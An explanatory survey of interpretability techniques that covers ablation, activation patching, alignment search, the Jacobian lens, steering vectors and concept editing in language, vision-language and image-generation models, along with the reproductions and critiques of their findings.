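When earlier layers were ablated, most of the compensation came from attention. By layer 23 of 32, almost all of it came from neurons that suppressed the answer less. The last layers have few layers after them to make up for their loss.

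If switching off (ablating) a component lowers performance only slightly, the model may still have been using it. Another component may have taken over, or later layers may already have been canceling much of what the component added. Researchers can distinguish these cases by comparing components' direct effects before and after the ablation, or by also ablating the suspected backup. McGrath and colleagues warn that the more important a component is, the more likely the model is to withstand its ablation.

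Why models repair themselves is unclear. One earlier proposed explanation was dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, but this model was trained without it. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training occasionally breaks parts of a network, which would favor backups. They ablated whole layers in one model and measured only the score of the top answer, so their results do not show whether later layers also replace other information that the ablated layer would have supplied.

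### Damage and content

A large drop can also be misleading, because a language model needs some components to produce sensible text at all, and ablating one of them would disrupt its recall of every fact. To claim that a component matters specifically for one concept, researchers also have to measure how ablating it affects everything else, and compare these effects with those of ablating other components.

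Bau and colleagues used ablation to repair a GAN. In about ten minutes, they picked out 20 units that were active where pictures had visible flaws. Switching these units off in affected pictures reduced the distance to real photographs from 43.16 to 27.14, while switching off 20 random units left it at 43.17. People judged the repaired picture more realistic than the original 72.4% of the time, compared with 49.9% when random units were switched off.

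When researchers search through many components, some will seem important by chance. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, compare this to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain activity that predicted the emotions in the photographs, because it did not correct for the number of places tested. Méloux and colleagues point out that even causal methods can give plausible explanations of networks with random weights. They recommend testing each finding against explicit alternative explanations.

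Even a specific and repeatable drop in performance does not reveal what information the ablated component carried. To continue "The secretaries near the cars" with "have", a model might use one component that identifies "secretaries" as the subject and another that registers that the subject is plural. Ablating either one could cause the same mistake, making the model write "has".

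## Swapping internal activity between inputs

To find out what information a component carries, researchers can replace its activity on one sentence with its activity on another. For example, they can run the model on "The secretaries near the cars" and copy in the component's activity from "The secretary near the cars", which differs only in the subject's number. If the component carries that number, the model should continue with "has" rather than "have". If the component marks which word is the subject, the swap should change nothing, because the subject is the second word in both sentences.

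This technique is activation patching. It takes four steps:

1. Run the model on a base input and record its output.
2. Run it on a source input that differs in one chosen respect, and save the activations.
3. Run the base input again, but overwrite the activation at one place with the saved one from the source.
4. Measure how far the output has moved from the base answer toward the source answer.

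If m is the score of "has" minus the score of "have", the usual measure is

effect = (m after patching − m on base) / (m on source − m on base)

Suppose m is −4 on the base sentence, 4 on the source sentence and 2 after patching. The effect is then 6/8, or 0.75.

Patching resembles resample ablation, since both use values that the component produces on real inputs. In patching, however, researchers choose the source input so that they can predict a particular new answer. General damage to a model can easily make its answer wrong, but is much less likely to produce the predicted one.

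*MicroLens* (2026) gives an example from Gemma-3-4B-it, a small open language model. The base prompt ended with a question about Russia, and the source prompt was identical except that it named Japan. Copying the activation at the country's name from the source run into the base run changed the answer at layers up to 21 and had no effect at later layers. By then, the relevant information had already moved to later tokens. When a patch fails at a late layer, the activation may therefore still contain the concept, even though the model no longer uses it there. Causal tracing is a variant that corrupts the base input with noise and copies in activations from an intact run. Researchers have used it to decide where to edit facts.

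### Learning which directions to swap

Copying a whole activation from one input to another replaces all the information it contains. To swap one concept and leave the rest unchanged, researchers need to know which directions in the activation represent that concept. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search, which learns those directions.

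The search starts from a guess about the steps a model goes through. In one of their tasks, a network sees four objects and has to output "true" if both pairs match or neither does. A natural guess is that it first works out whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. Consider these inputs:

| Input | First pair | Second pair | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base: A, A, B, C | match | no match | false |
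| Source: D, E, F, F | no match | match | false |

If researchers copy only the result for the first pair from the source into the base, the output should become "true", because neither pair would then count as a match. Copying the whole activation would give "false", as on the source. Researchers can use this difference to test whether the chosen directions carry the first pair's result and nothing about the other pair.

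For a set of directions with projection matrix P, the patched activation is

h_patched = h_base + P(h_source − h_base)

Gradient descent adjusts the directions, but not the model's weights, until swaps on many pairs of inputs give the predicted outputs. Researchers then test the directions on new pairs. Geiger and colleagues used this method to find structure that earlier methods had missed because those methods assigned each step a separate group of neurons. Restricting the search to straight directions matters because researchers have proved that sufficiently flexible alignments can fit almost any guess.

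### A successful swap along an unused direction

Even a single straight direction can mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give an example with three hidden numbers. For an input x, the network computes

h = (x, 0, x), output = 2h₂ + h₃

The output always equals x, and x reaches it only through the third number. The first number also equals x but has no effect on the output. The second number would affect the output, but it is always zero.

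Now take a base input of x = 1 and a source input of x = −1, and patch along the direction (1, 1, 0):

- Base activation: (1, 0, 1), with output 1
- Source activation: (−1, 0, −1), with output −1
- Difference, source minus base: (−2, 0, −2)
- Part of the difference along (1, 1, 0): (−1, −1, 0)
- Patched activation: (0, −1, 1), with output 2 × (−1) + 1 = −1

The patch flips the output exactly as it would if (1, 1, 0) carried x to the output, but it doesn't change the third number, the only one the network normally uses. It takes the difference between the inputs from the first number and adds half of it to the second, giving the second a value of −1 that no normal input produces.

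Copying both of the first two numbers from the source changes the activation to (−1, 0, 1) but leaves the output at 1. A direction is suspect if swapping it changes the output but swapping a larger space that contains it does not.

Makelov and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2 Small, an early language model, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They applied distributed alignment search to a layer of neurons where copying the entire layer had almost no effect. The search still found a direction that substantially changed which name the model chose, but most of this effect disappeared when they removed the part of the direction that has no effect through the layer's outgoing weights. They also found a direction in the residual stream that changed the choice through the model's normal computation, at a place where earlier research had traced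 the relevant information. They concluded that patching directions is still useful but needs outside evidence about where the concept is.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) disputed the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They showed that some intuitive and desirable explanations also count as illusions under the technical definition. A network need not store a concept only along the directions that the next weights respond to, so a direction that does carry the concept may also contain a part that those weights ignore. They also argued that the illusions in real models were artifacts of how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the directions. They still credited the examples with moving the field forward.

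The reply gives good reason not to reject a direction just because part of it has no effect on the model's output. But a successful swap is still not sufficient evidence on its own, especially when researchers searched for the direction that makes swaps succeed.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues found directions for swapping without using the results of any swaps. They worked mainly with Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, gives every token in the vocabulary its own direction at each layer.

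They began by asking how a tiny change to the residual stream at one layer and position would change the stream after the last layer, both at that position and at later ones. A Jacobian is a matrix that records these rates of change. Suppose that raising one number by 0.01 raises a number in the final stream by 0.03 in one text and lowers it by 0.01 in another. The rates are 3 and −1, and their average is 1. Gurnee and colleagues averaged whole matrices in this way over 1,000 prompts and over all pairs of positions:

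J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for all t′ ≥ t

Here t is the position of the change, and t′ is the position where its effect is measured. Averaging discards effects specific to one text and leaves an estimate of what an activation generally makes the model more likely to output, either immediately or later.

To read an activation, they multiply it by this matrix and then apply the model's own last steps:

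lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

The norm function rescales the vector, W_U is the table that gives every token a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The highest-ranked tokens serve as a description of the activation. Without J_ℓ, this is the logit lens, an older method that treats a middle layer as if it were the last one.

*J-Space* (2026) compares the J-lens and the logit lens on the 34-layer Gemma 3 4B, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". "Spiders" appeared in the J-lens readout at layer 21 and ranked first from layers 22 to 24. The logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26, shortly before "eight" appeared at layer 29.

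A token's direction is its row in the matrix W_U J_ℓ. There are more tokens than dimensions, so combinations of these directions could describe any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the activations that can be built by adding non-negative multiples of only a few directions, typically at most 25. In the middle layers, about 25 directions were active at a typical position, and they explained at most 10% of the variation in activations beyond what random directions explained.

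### Turning a spider into an ant

The J-lens swap does not need a source run. It exchanges the amounts of two concepts within a single activation. If V is a matrix whose two columns are the directions for "spider" and "ant", the amounts are c = V⁺h, where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V. The swap is

h_patched = h + V(σ(c) − c)

where σ exchanges the two entries of c. Suppose "spider" is (1, 0, 0), "ant" is (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the activation is (3, 0, 5). The activation contains three units of spider and no ant, so c = (3, 0). After the swap, c = (0, 3) and the activation is (1.8, 2.4, 5). The 5 stays the same because it lies outside both directions. The pseudoinverse is necessary because the two directions overlap. A simple dot product would have found 1.8 units of "ant" in the original activation.

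Gurnee and colleagues used the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Neither the prompt nor the answer contains the word "spider", but it appeared in the J-lens readout in the middle layers. Swapping "spider" for "ant" at every position changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions that required an unspoken intermediate step, similar swaps made the expected new answer the model's top-ranked answer in 54% of cases on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

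The "spider" direction may already contain some "8", so that the swap changes the answer directly. To check this, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers themselves. Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect about 17% earlier in the layers, which suggests that the model uses the concept before it has computed the answer. An arithmetic problem, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, gave matching evidence. The J-lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers, and ordinary activation patching confirmed that those layers mattered for the calculation.

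Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) also reports a test of whether different questions draw on the same representation. The same swap, replacing "France" with "China", changed the answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency to Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan. If each kind of question relied on a separate representation of the country, one swap should not have changed all four answers.

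The method is less reliable than that example suggests. Over 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, the swap produced the predicted answer 76 times, or 40%. Doubling its strength raised this to 101, or 53%. The swap worked best for countries and poorly for number words. Failures were most common when the original concept was only weakly present in the readout. One reason is that exchanging two amounts close to zero barely changes the activation. The model may also represent small numbers along different directions from the number words.

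J-lens directions raise a version of Makelov and colleagues' concern, because the method selects directions for their effect on the output. A swap might therefore work by pushing along an influential direction that the model does not normally use for the concept. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by building a second set of directions from average activations on prompts that implied each concept. They split each direction into a part inside the J-space, which typically held 10–15% of the variation, and a remainder. Over 90 questions, swapping the J-space part changed the answer as predicted in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the much larger remainder. When they also held the J-space amounts at their normal values, the remainder's success rate fell to 6%. This is fairly strong evidence that the model ordinarily routes these intermediate concepts through the J-space.

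### Tasks that a swap leaves alone

A concept can matter to a task even when the J-lens swap doesn't affect the task. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 Spanish passages that never named their language, each with a question, and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the question's activations.

| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
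| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether a passage with one French sentence switches languages | Yes | Yes |

When this was repeated with eight passages, the swap changed the answers about the language in nearly every trial but had little effect on continuing the passage or spotting the change of language. "Spanish" appeared in the readout about equally often in all these tasks, so you could not tell from its presence there whether the model would use it.

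A test on line lengths gave a similar result. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with regular line breaks, it broke its lines at about the right length, but no numbers appeared in the J-lens readout. When the model was asked for the length, numbers did appear, and replacing those in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed its answer from 46 to 65. The same swap did not move the line breaks, so the model must also track line length in some other form.

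Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model uses the J-space for explicit reports and flexible reasoning but can bypass it for well-practiced processing. They compare it to the global workspace, a proposed system in the human brain that makes selected information available to many mental processes. They acknowledge that they cannot predict which tasks will need the J-space, so calling a task "automatic" partly just means that the model can still do it after the intervention.

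### Deleting the J-space

To test the J-space more broadly, Anthropic researchers removed the ten most active J-lens directions at every position across a band of layers. They kept the directions for words the model was about to output, so that any damage would reflect lost reasoning and not an inability to say the answer. Anthropic describes this as deleting the J-space entirely, although a typical position has about 25 active directions, more than the ten removed.

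Even when the intervention covered the widest band of layers, Sonnet 4.5 performed about as well as usual at classifying sentiment, judging whether sentences were grammatical, finding the odd one out, answering multiple-choice questions and extracting answers from a passage. It also predicted most ordinary text much as before. But its accuracy on questions with an unspoken intermediate step fell to nearly zero, and its scores on analogies, summaries, translation, simple ciphers, trivia and sonnet writing dropped well below those of the smaller Haiku 4.5 when intact.

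Writing out the steps of a math problem protected the model from much of the damage, and it did far better than when it had to answer the same problems directly. This fits the idea that the J-space holds intermediate results the model has not written down.

The results for factual knowledge are less clear. Anthropic lists recalling simple facts among the abilities that do not involve the J-space, yet the model lost much of its ability to answer trivia questions. Its ability to choose a fact from a list declined much less than its ability to produce one.

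### Limits and replications

The J-lens can name only concepts that correspond to single tokens. "Prompt injection", for example, appears as two separate words that the reader has to connect. A readout that contains "spider", "legs" and "eight" also does not show how the model relates them. Readouts from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. These layers may have no such concepts, or an average of linear effects may describe them badly. Gurnee and colleagues also could not interpret some readouts from later layers.

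*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) is a set of reviews that Anthropic invited. In it, Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, considers the J-lens a useful approximation. He expects errors in the directions to do more harm in interventions than in readouts, because an ablation may remove only part of a concept and adding a direction also adds its errors. Nanda and two colleagues reproduced some of the findings on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. On some prompts, however, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate concept, which weakens the evidence from those prompts that the model used the intermediate concept before reaching the answer.

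*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows that the method favors directions along which small changes grow strongly through the remaining layers and do so consistently across positions. J-lens directions are therefore influential partly because of how the method finds them. This does not account for the selective effects, such as a swap that changes the named language but not the continuation. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues take no position on whether these directions form a workspace.

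Those selective effects are also the hardest to reproduce. *JLence*, a reproduction on open models with up to 9 billion parameters, found that swapping "France" for "China" again changed all four kinds of answer. But on the largest model, Gemma-2-9B, the same edit also made the model name Beijing as the capital of Germany, with a probability of 0.72. On Qwen2.5-7B, that probability stayed at about 0.005. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the language the models named, but also made them continue the passage in French.

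Deletion was no more selective. On Gemma-2-9B, removing J-space directions lowered scores on multi-step reasoning by 35.6%, compared with 31.8% for an equal number of random directions. These models are far smaller than the ones Gurnee and colleagues used, and the deletion method removed one fixed set of directions instead of the most active ones at each position. Either difference could explain the failure. For now, the evidence that the J-space handles reasoning but not routine processing comes mainly from Anthropic's own models.

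How well the readout works also seems to depend on the model. In *J Lens a failed replication on GPT 2*, the J-lens ranked correct answers lower than the logit lens did in all 11 layers tested. Using 150 text sequences instead of 30 to compute the Jacobians made little difference. In *JLence*, the logit lens did at least as well as the J-lens in the middle layers of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but the J-lens did better in a 7-billion-parameter model.

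A swap can fail if it is made at the wrong layer, even when the concept has a suitable token. *MicroLens* tested swaps on a prompt that asked Gemma-3-4B-it for opposites. Replacing "undue" with "rural" produced "urban", but only at layers 18 to 20. At layer 12, the J-lens did not yet detect either word, and from layer 21, information about the original word had already passed to later tokens. Swapping "comfortable" and "unfold" never worked, because the J-lens did not rank "comfortable" among its top five words until layer 23.

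### Swapping the text inside an image generator

In an image generator, researchers can swap what the picture receives from the prompt. Jiang and colleagues did this when they removed nudity by feeding a neutral wording to the top 5% of places in a visual autoregressive model. Their method, LoCo, gives each place (a layer, scale and grid position) a score:

score = length of (Σ attention weight × value vector), summed over the concept's words

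The calculation does this for each attention head, joins the resulting vectors, and then takes the length of the joined vector. Jiang and colleagues averaged the scores over many prompts to rank the places. The neutral wording for "The Batman walking in a snowy forest" was "a person walking in a snowy forest".

The swap also reduced the number of pictures that a classifier marked as violent, from 1,282 to 251 on Infinity-8B. Ordinary pictures again became much worse, and their distance from real photographs (FID, where lower is better) rose from 29.3 to 46.2. On HunyuanImage-3.0, the number of violent pictures detected fell from 1,066 to 245, while FID rose from 26.4 to 44.6.

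Jiang and colleagues tested whether the choice of places mattered by running the swap at different sets of places on 500 prompts for various concepts. They scored the resulting pictures with CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a text. The table shows the scores for Infinity.

| Places changed | Match with the target concept | Match with the background |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.284 | 0.312 |
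| Top 5% | 0.185 | 0.311 |
| Random 5% | 0.252 | 0.264 |
| Bottom 5% | 0.282 | 0.311 |

The comparison with the bottom 5% is not very informative because the concept's words contribute almost nothing to those places, so changing the words could hardly affect them. The random places are a better control. Changing them removed less of the concept and damaged the background more than changing the top places did. The top places overlapped by about 84% between different prompts for the same concept, but by only about 4% between different concepts.

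These results are evidence of where a concept enters the picture, not where the model stores its knowledge of it. The background scores come from prompts that contain the target concept, whereas FID comes from ordinary captions. That may be why the swap can appear to preserve the scene when judged by background scores but clearly harm pictures when judged by FID.

### Changing the prompt midway through denoising

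Diffusion models allow another kind of swap, because each denoising step starts from the picture left by the previous one. Researchers can start a picture with one prompt and finish it with another, which in effect patches the state of one run into a run with a different prompt. Sammani, Deligiannis and colleagues (2025) used this swap in *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions* to find out how late a concept can still enter a picture.

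One study changed the prompt partway through image generation, for example from "a realistic photo of a person" to "a realistic photo of an old person". If the finished picture shows an old person, the concept could still be added at that step. The study used starting noise that did not already lead to the concept, and repeated the test with many switching times and random starts. A vision-language model judged whether each finished picture contained the concept. The tests covered about 800 combinations of concepts and settings in five image models.

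Season, weather, time of day, color and overall style had to be introduced early in denoising. Age and gender could usually be introduced until about the middle, and accessories could be introduced latest. In Stable Diffusion XL, the chance of successfully adding an accessory was still 50% with about 41% of denoising left. The early timing for style differs from the earlier studies of Stable Diffusion that placed it in the middle steps. This may be partly because "style" here included sketches and paintings, which differ from photographs in shape as well as texture.

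The deadline also depended on the model and the scene. Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev, which use a newer training method called rectified flow, generally fixed concepts earlier than the older diffusion models. A baby could be added to a playground at a later step than to a bus stop, and a cat could be added to a living room later than a horse could. So a model has no single deadline for a concept such as "baby" or "horse", and unusual combinations need more of the remaining steps to take shape.

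Sammani and colleagues also tried the reverse, removing a concept that was in the prompt at the start. They found these results less stable and harder to interpret, so they based their main conclusions on adding concepts. Those conclusions therefore do not establish how late a concept can be removed.

They then used the deadlines to edit pictures. Switching prompts at the point where success was 50% scored better than two existing editing methods, both at preserving the original picture and at matching the new prompt. Switching earlier made the requested change stronger but altered more of the picture. At the 70% point, the edited pictures matched the new prompt even better, but NTI+P2P, one of the existing methods, preserved more of the original (0.867 against 0.835 on a CLIP similarity score).

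## Adding a concept to a model's activations

In steering, researchers add a concept's direction to the model's activations while it runs, whether or not the input is related to the concept. This avoids a problem with swaps, which exchange one concept for another and so work badly when the original concept is barely present.

The simplest way to get a direction is to subtract two averages. Researchers run the model on texts that show the concept and on texts that don't, and average each group's activations at one layer:

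v = (mean activation with the concept) − (mean activation without it)

While the model writes, they add a multiple of v at each token:

h_steered = h + αv

Here α is the steering strength. Suppose activations average (3, 1, 4) for polite replies and (1, 1, 3) for blunt ones. Then v = (2, 0, 1), and setting α = 2 turns the activation (1, 2, 3) into (5, 2, 5). The second number stays the same because its average is the same in both groups. But v includes every average difference between the groups, wanted or not. If the polite examples are also longer, steering toward politeness may lengthen the replies.

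The method is unreliable. Earlier studies had found that it worked for some behaviors and backfired for others. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) then tested it on 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behavior and personality. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for LLM Steering* (Gao, 2026) also describes how a vector that works on one input can fail on another, which is hard to explain if the concept has a single direction that works for every input.

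### Strength and side effects

Weak steering may have no effect and strong steering may turn the output into nonsense, so researchers try a range of strengths and measure how often the concept appears, how fluent the text is, and how well the model still does other things. *A sober look at steering vectors for LLMs* warns that steering tends to make models worse, often by a lot, and that many papers don't check for this or underestimate it. It recommends comparing the model with and without steering, using small versions of popular benchmarks and the model's perplexity (how badly it predicts a text) on well-written conversations.

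Comparing two methods at the same α is meaningless, because one vector may be ten times as long as the other. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) instead plots side effects against how strongly the concept shows in the output. The side effects include social bias, false answers, refusals of harmless requests and compliance with harmful ones.

### Directions learned by gradient descent

Researchers can also learn v by gradient descent, keeping the model's weights fixed and adjusting v until the steered model assigns a high probability to example replies that contain the concept. This method chooses v to produce the wanted output rather than to describe how two sets of activations differ on average.

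Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, train the vector on pairs of replies to the same instruction, one with the concept and one without. When they add v, training favors the reply with the concept. When they remove v, it favors the ordinary reply. Removal here means

h_removed = h − (ReLU(h·v) / ‖v‖²) v

where ‖v‖ is the length of v. This subtracts the activation's component along v, but only when that component is positive.

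An earlier method also used pairs of replies, but it measured progress relative to the unsteered model, which encouraged the steered model to behave similarly. Wu and colleagues suspect that this makes steering less effective when the desired behavior is unusual. For example, researchers wanted Golden Gate Claude, a steered version of Anthropic's model, to do things like bring up the Golden Gate Bridge when answering a programming question, which an unsteered model would almost never do.

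### AxBench

An overlapping team had introduced AxBench earlier in 2025 to compare steering with the obvious alternatives, which are asking for the concept in the prompt and fine-tuning the model. The benchmark covers 500 concepts, such as "terms related to apple trees", on the language models Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each concept, it supplies 72 example replies with the concept and 72 without. The steered model then answers ordinary instructions, and another language model rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 on three things: whether it contains the concept, whether it follows the instruction, and whether it is fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

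score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer that scores 2 for fluency and for following the instruction but 1 for the concept gets an overall score of 3/(1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 1.5. If any of the three scores is zero, the overall score is zero, as when a fluent answer leaves out the concept or an answer about the concept is incoherent.

In AxBench's tests of adding a concept, prompting worked best, followed by fine-tuning and then methods that add a direction. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned list. AxBench also tested how well each method detects a concept in a text, and the difference of means was among the best, so a direction that is good for detecting a concept is not necessarily good for adding it.

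Prompting has an unfair advantage over steering because developers train these models to follow instructions, but it is easier to defeat. When Wu and colleagues used steering to suppress a concept, the suppression kept working against adversarial prompts that got around a written instruction to avoid the concept.

Several later methods narrowed the gap with prompting. On Gemma models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, the preference training of Wu and colleagues beat the older training objectives and came substantially closer to prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench was unfair to sparse autoencoders because it relied on automatically written descriptions of the features and used the same strength for all of them. They instead matched features with the tags that users put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and chose a separate strength for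 each feature. On Gemma-2-9B, the features then scored close to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the weights, although prompting still did better. The comparison somewhat favors the features, because the LoRA score comes from AxBench's original concepts, while the forum tags are simpler and raised the scores for prompting too. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage" and recommend it more for research than for products.

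*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports that on Gemma-2-2B, LoRA scored 0.914 out of 2 and a small add-on called a shift adapter scored 0.867. It also shows a risk of choosing settings by this score alone. Raising one adapter setting tenfold increased the score from 0.851 to 0.867 but reduced the gain in overlap with reference answers from 0.090 to 0.064.

### Pushing harder on some tokens

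Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, compared how prompts and steering vectors change a model's activations. They had a model write a reply under an instruction to show some trait, then ran the same reply through the model without the instruction. Subtracting the two sets of activations gives the change the instruction caused at each token. In the language model Llama-3.2-3B, an instruction to be sycophantic changed the activations a lot at some tokens and very little at others, whereas ordinary steering changes them equally at every token.

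Their replacement lets the activation determine the strength:

h_steered = h + α · ReLU(w·h + b) · v

If w·h + b is −1 at some token, the ReLU outputs 0 and the method adds nothing to that token's activation. If w·h + b is 3, the method adds 3αv. Heyman and Vandeputte train w, b and v to reproduce the instruction's effect, using replies in which the model followed the instruction. The method beat existing steering methods, especially when the text had to stay coherent, and compared favorably with prompting on AxBench. They acknowledge that some instructions do not act along a single direction.

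A push of this kind can also be permanent. If a layer computes Wx from its input x, replacing W with W + vsᵀ makes it compute

(W + vsᵀ)x = Wx + (s·x)v

which is steering along v with a strength of s·x. ZhiW (2026), in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, uses this equivalence to explain a widely shared result in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra improved the math of a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, by editing its weights without any training. The small model tended to get stuck repeating itself. Astra wrote short texts with and without repetition, used them to find a direction, and changed the weights so that the model pushed its own activations along it. What looked like a new way of programming weights was a variant of difference-based steering.

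### Steering an image generator

Researchers steer image generators in the same way. Baek and colleagues, for example, added an average difference between missing and present objects to the activations of FLUX. In older diffusion models, researchers often add a direction to the "h-space", the narrowest layer in the middle of the network. Concept Sliders (Gandikota et al., 2023) instead train a small LoRA addition to the weights for each concept. For age, training shifts the model's noise predictions toward those for "old" and away from those for "young". The user can then adjust the strength of the addition.

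Concept Guidance needs neither a stored direction nor training. Röhrich, Hans and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Guidance*, built it on classifier-free guidance, which most text-to-image diffusion models already use. At each denoising step, the network predicts the noise both with and without the prompt, and the sampler moves past the prompted prediction:

ε_guided = (1 − λ) ε_without + λ ε_with

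If one number in the prediction is 1 without the prompt and 3 with it, then λ = 2 gives −1 + 6 = 5. This exaggerates the influence of the whole prompt. Concept Guidance exaggerates the influence of the layers that matter most for one concept. It takes three steps:

1. For each layer i, generate pictures while pushing away from the prediction that the network makes with that layer skipped. Score the pictures for the concept, and call the average p_i.
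2. Keep the best few layers. Give each a weight ω_i = p_i − p₀, where p₀ is the score without any skipping.
3. When generating new pictures, average the predictions made with each of these layers skipped, using those weights, and push away from the average:

ε_final = (1 − λ) ε_skipped + λ ε_guided

If skipping one layer in this way raised the score by 0.03 and skipping another raised it by 0.01, the two resulting predictions get weights of ¾ and ¼. The direction of the push changes at every step because it depends on the unfinished picture. Each extra skipped layer adds another prediction to every step, so the method slows generation.

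Röhrich and colleagues tested legible text, well-formed hands and general attractiveness on four models, and report an average improvement of 8.1% over classifier-free guidance. Much of this average comes from hands in PixArt-α, where the score rose 42%, from 0.357 to 0.509. The other ten gains ranged from 0.5% to 6.1%. The targets are also mostly matters of quality, so the experiments show that the method can improve a hand but don't test whether it can add an object that the prompt leaves out.

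The study adds evidence about where concepts are located. A separate measure is based on how much mentioning a concept in the prompt changes the noise prediction when a layer is missing. Its correlations with the layers' scores ranged from 0.69 to 0.96. The layers with the highest values differed between concepts and were often in the middle of the network.

### Removing an object is easier than inserting one

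Vision-language models write text about pictures. An image encoder converts a photograph into a grid of activations, one for each patch, and a language model takes them as input along with the prompt. In *Concepts Are Distributions*, Bhattacharjee (2026) edited these activations in LLaVA-1.5-7B to test whether it would describe a different scene, without changing the photograph or the model's weights.

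Projecting an object's direction out of the patches that covered the object removed it from 39.3% of captions, compared with 0.7% for a random direction of matching size. Inserting an absent object worked less well. The best single direction, which came from the object's name, got the new object into 32.0% of captions, and most other directions did much worse.

Bhattacharjee's explanation is that the patches of a real object differ from one another in a structured way. Suppose an object covers two patches with activations (5, 1) and (1, 5). Their mean is (3, 3), and the first number is high when the second is low. Filling both patches with the mean loses this pattern. Shuffling each number between patches can give (5, 5) and (1, 1), which keeps the values but reverses the relationship. Covariance measures how the numbers vary together. To find out which of these properties matter, Bhattacharjee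 replaced an object's patches in 150 photographs with versions of a different object's activations:

| Replacement for the object's patches | Captions that named the new object |
|---|---|
| The new object's mean activation in every patch | 6.7% |
| Its activations, with each number shuffled between patches | 20.0% |
| Random draws with its mean and covariance | 52.7% |
| Its actual activations from another photograph | 50.0% |

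The random draws contain no real activation, yet they worked about as well as the real object. Bhattacharjee then stored each concept as a mean and four main directions of variation, estimated from up to twelve images. This takes 20 kilobytes and raised the rate to 59.3%. When the edited model was asked directly whether the new object was present, its answer was yes in 88.0% of cases, up from 2.0% before the edit. For an unrelated absent object, the answer was yes in 5.3% of cases.

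The insertions damage the rest of the description. On a second set of photographs, captions kept 39% of their other content words after this edit and 55% after an edit along the best single direction. The difference between removal and insertion is also smaller than the examples suggest, because removal along one direction failed more often than not at the strength that gave 39.3%. Comparing both effects of the same edit gives better evidence of this difference. Filling the patches with a mean activation removed the old object from 44.0% of captions but inserted the new one in only 6.7%. Many kinds of damage can stop a model from recognizing a truck, but few will make it identify a giraffe instead.

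Single vectors can sometimes insert objects, however. In *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics*, Feucht, Krojer and colleagues (2026) found attention heads that vision-language models use to read words in pictures, and showed that these heads can also pick up the content of image patches without text. They subtracted a vector for one concept and added a vector for another, changing only the part of the activations that these heads read. Qwen3-VL-2B then described an ant as "an iPod resting on a green plant stem". These examples come from a different model and give no general success rate, but they make it harder to conclude that insertion always needs a distribution. The directions Bhattacharjee tested were poor for insertion, but a direction chosen to match what later heads read may do better.

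### One direction, four tasks

A vector that steers well may still violate the linear representation hypothesis's predictions about scaling and addition. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, built counterexamples to both predictions in ordinary language models.

In one experiment, Hewitt used gradient descent to learn a single vector that steers for four tasks, each at its own strength and not at the other three. One of the tasks is to write with negative sentiment. In the other experiment, Hewitt learned two vectors that each steer for a different task, but whose sum steers for an unrelated third task.

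A few ordinary neurons are enough to make this possible. Let r be the amount added along one direction, and suppose later layers compute

A = ReLU(r − 1) − 2 ReLU(r − 2) + ReLU(r − 3)

B = ReLU(r − 3) − 2 ReLU(r − 4) + ReLU(r − 5)

When the push has size r = 2, A is 1 and B is 0. At r = 4, A is 0 and B is 1. If A makes the text gloomy and B makes it rhyme, doubling the push from 2 to 4 makes the text rhyme instead of making it gloomy. Combining two directions can also have unexpected effects. If a and b are the amounts added along two directions, the neurons ReLU(a − b), ReLU(b − a) and ReLU(a + b − 1) can each control a different behavior. Adding one unit along the first direction then turns on only the first behavior, adding one unit along the second turns on only the second, and adding one unit along both turns on only the third.

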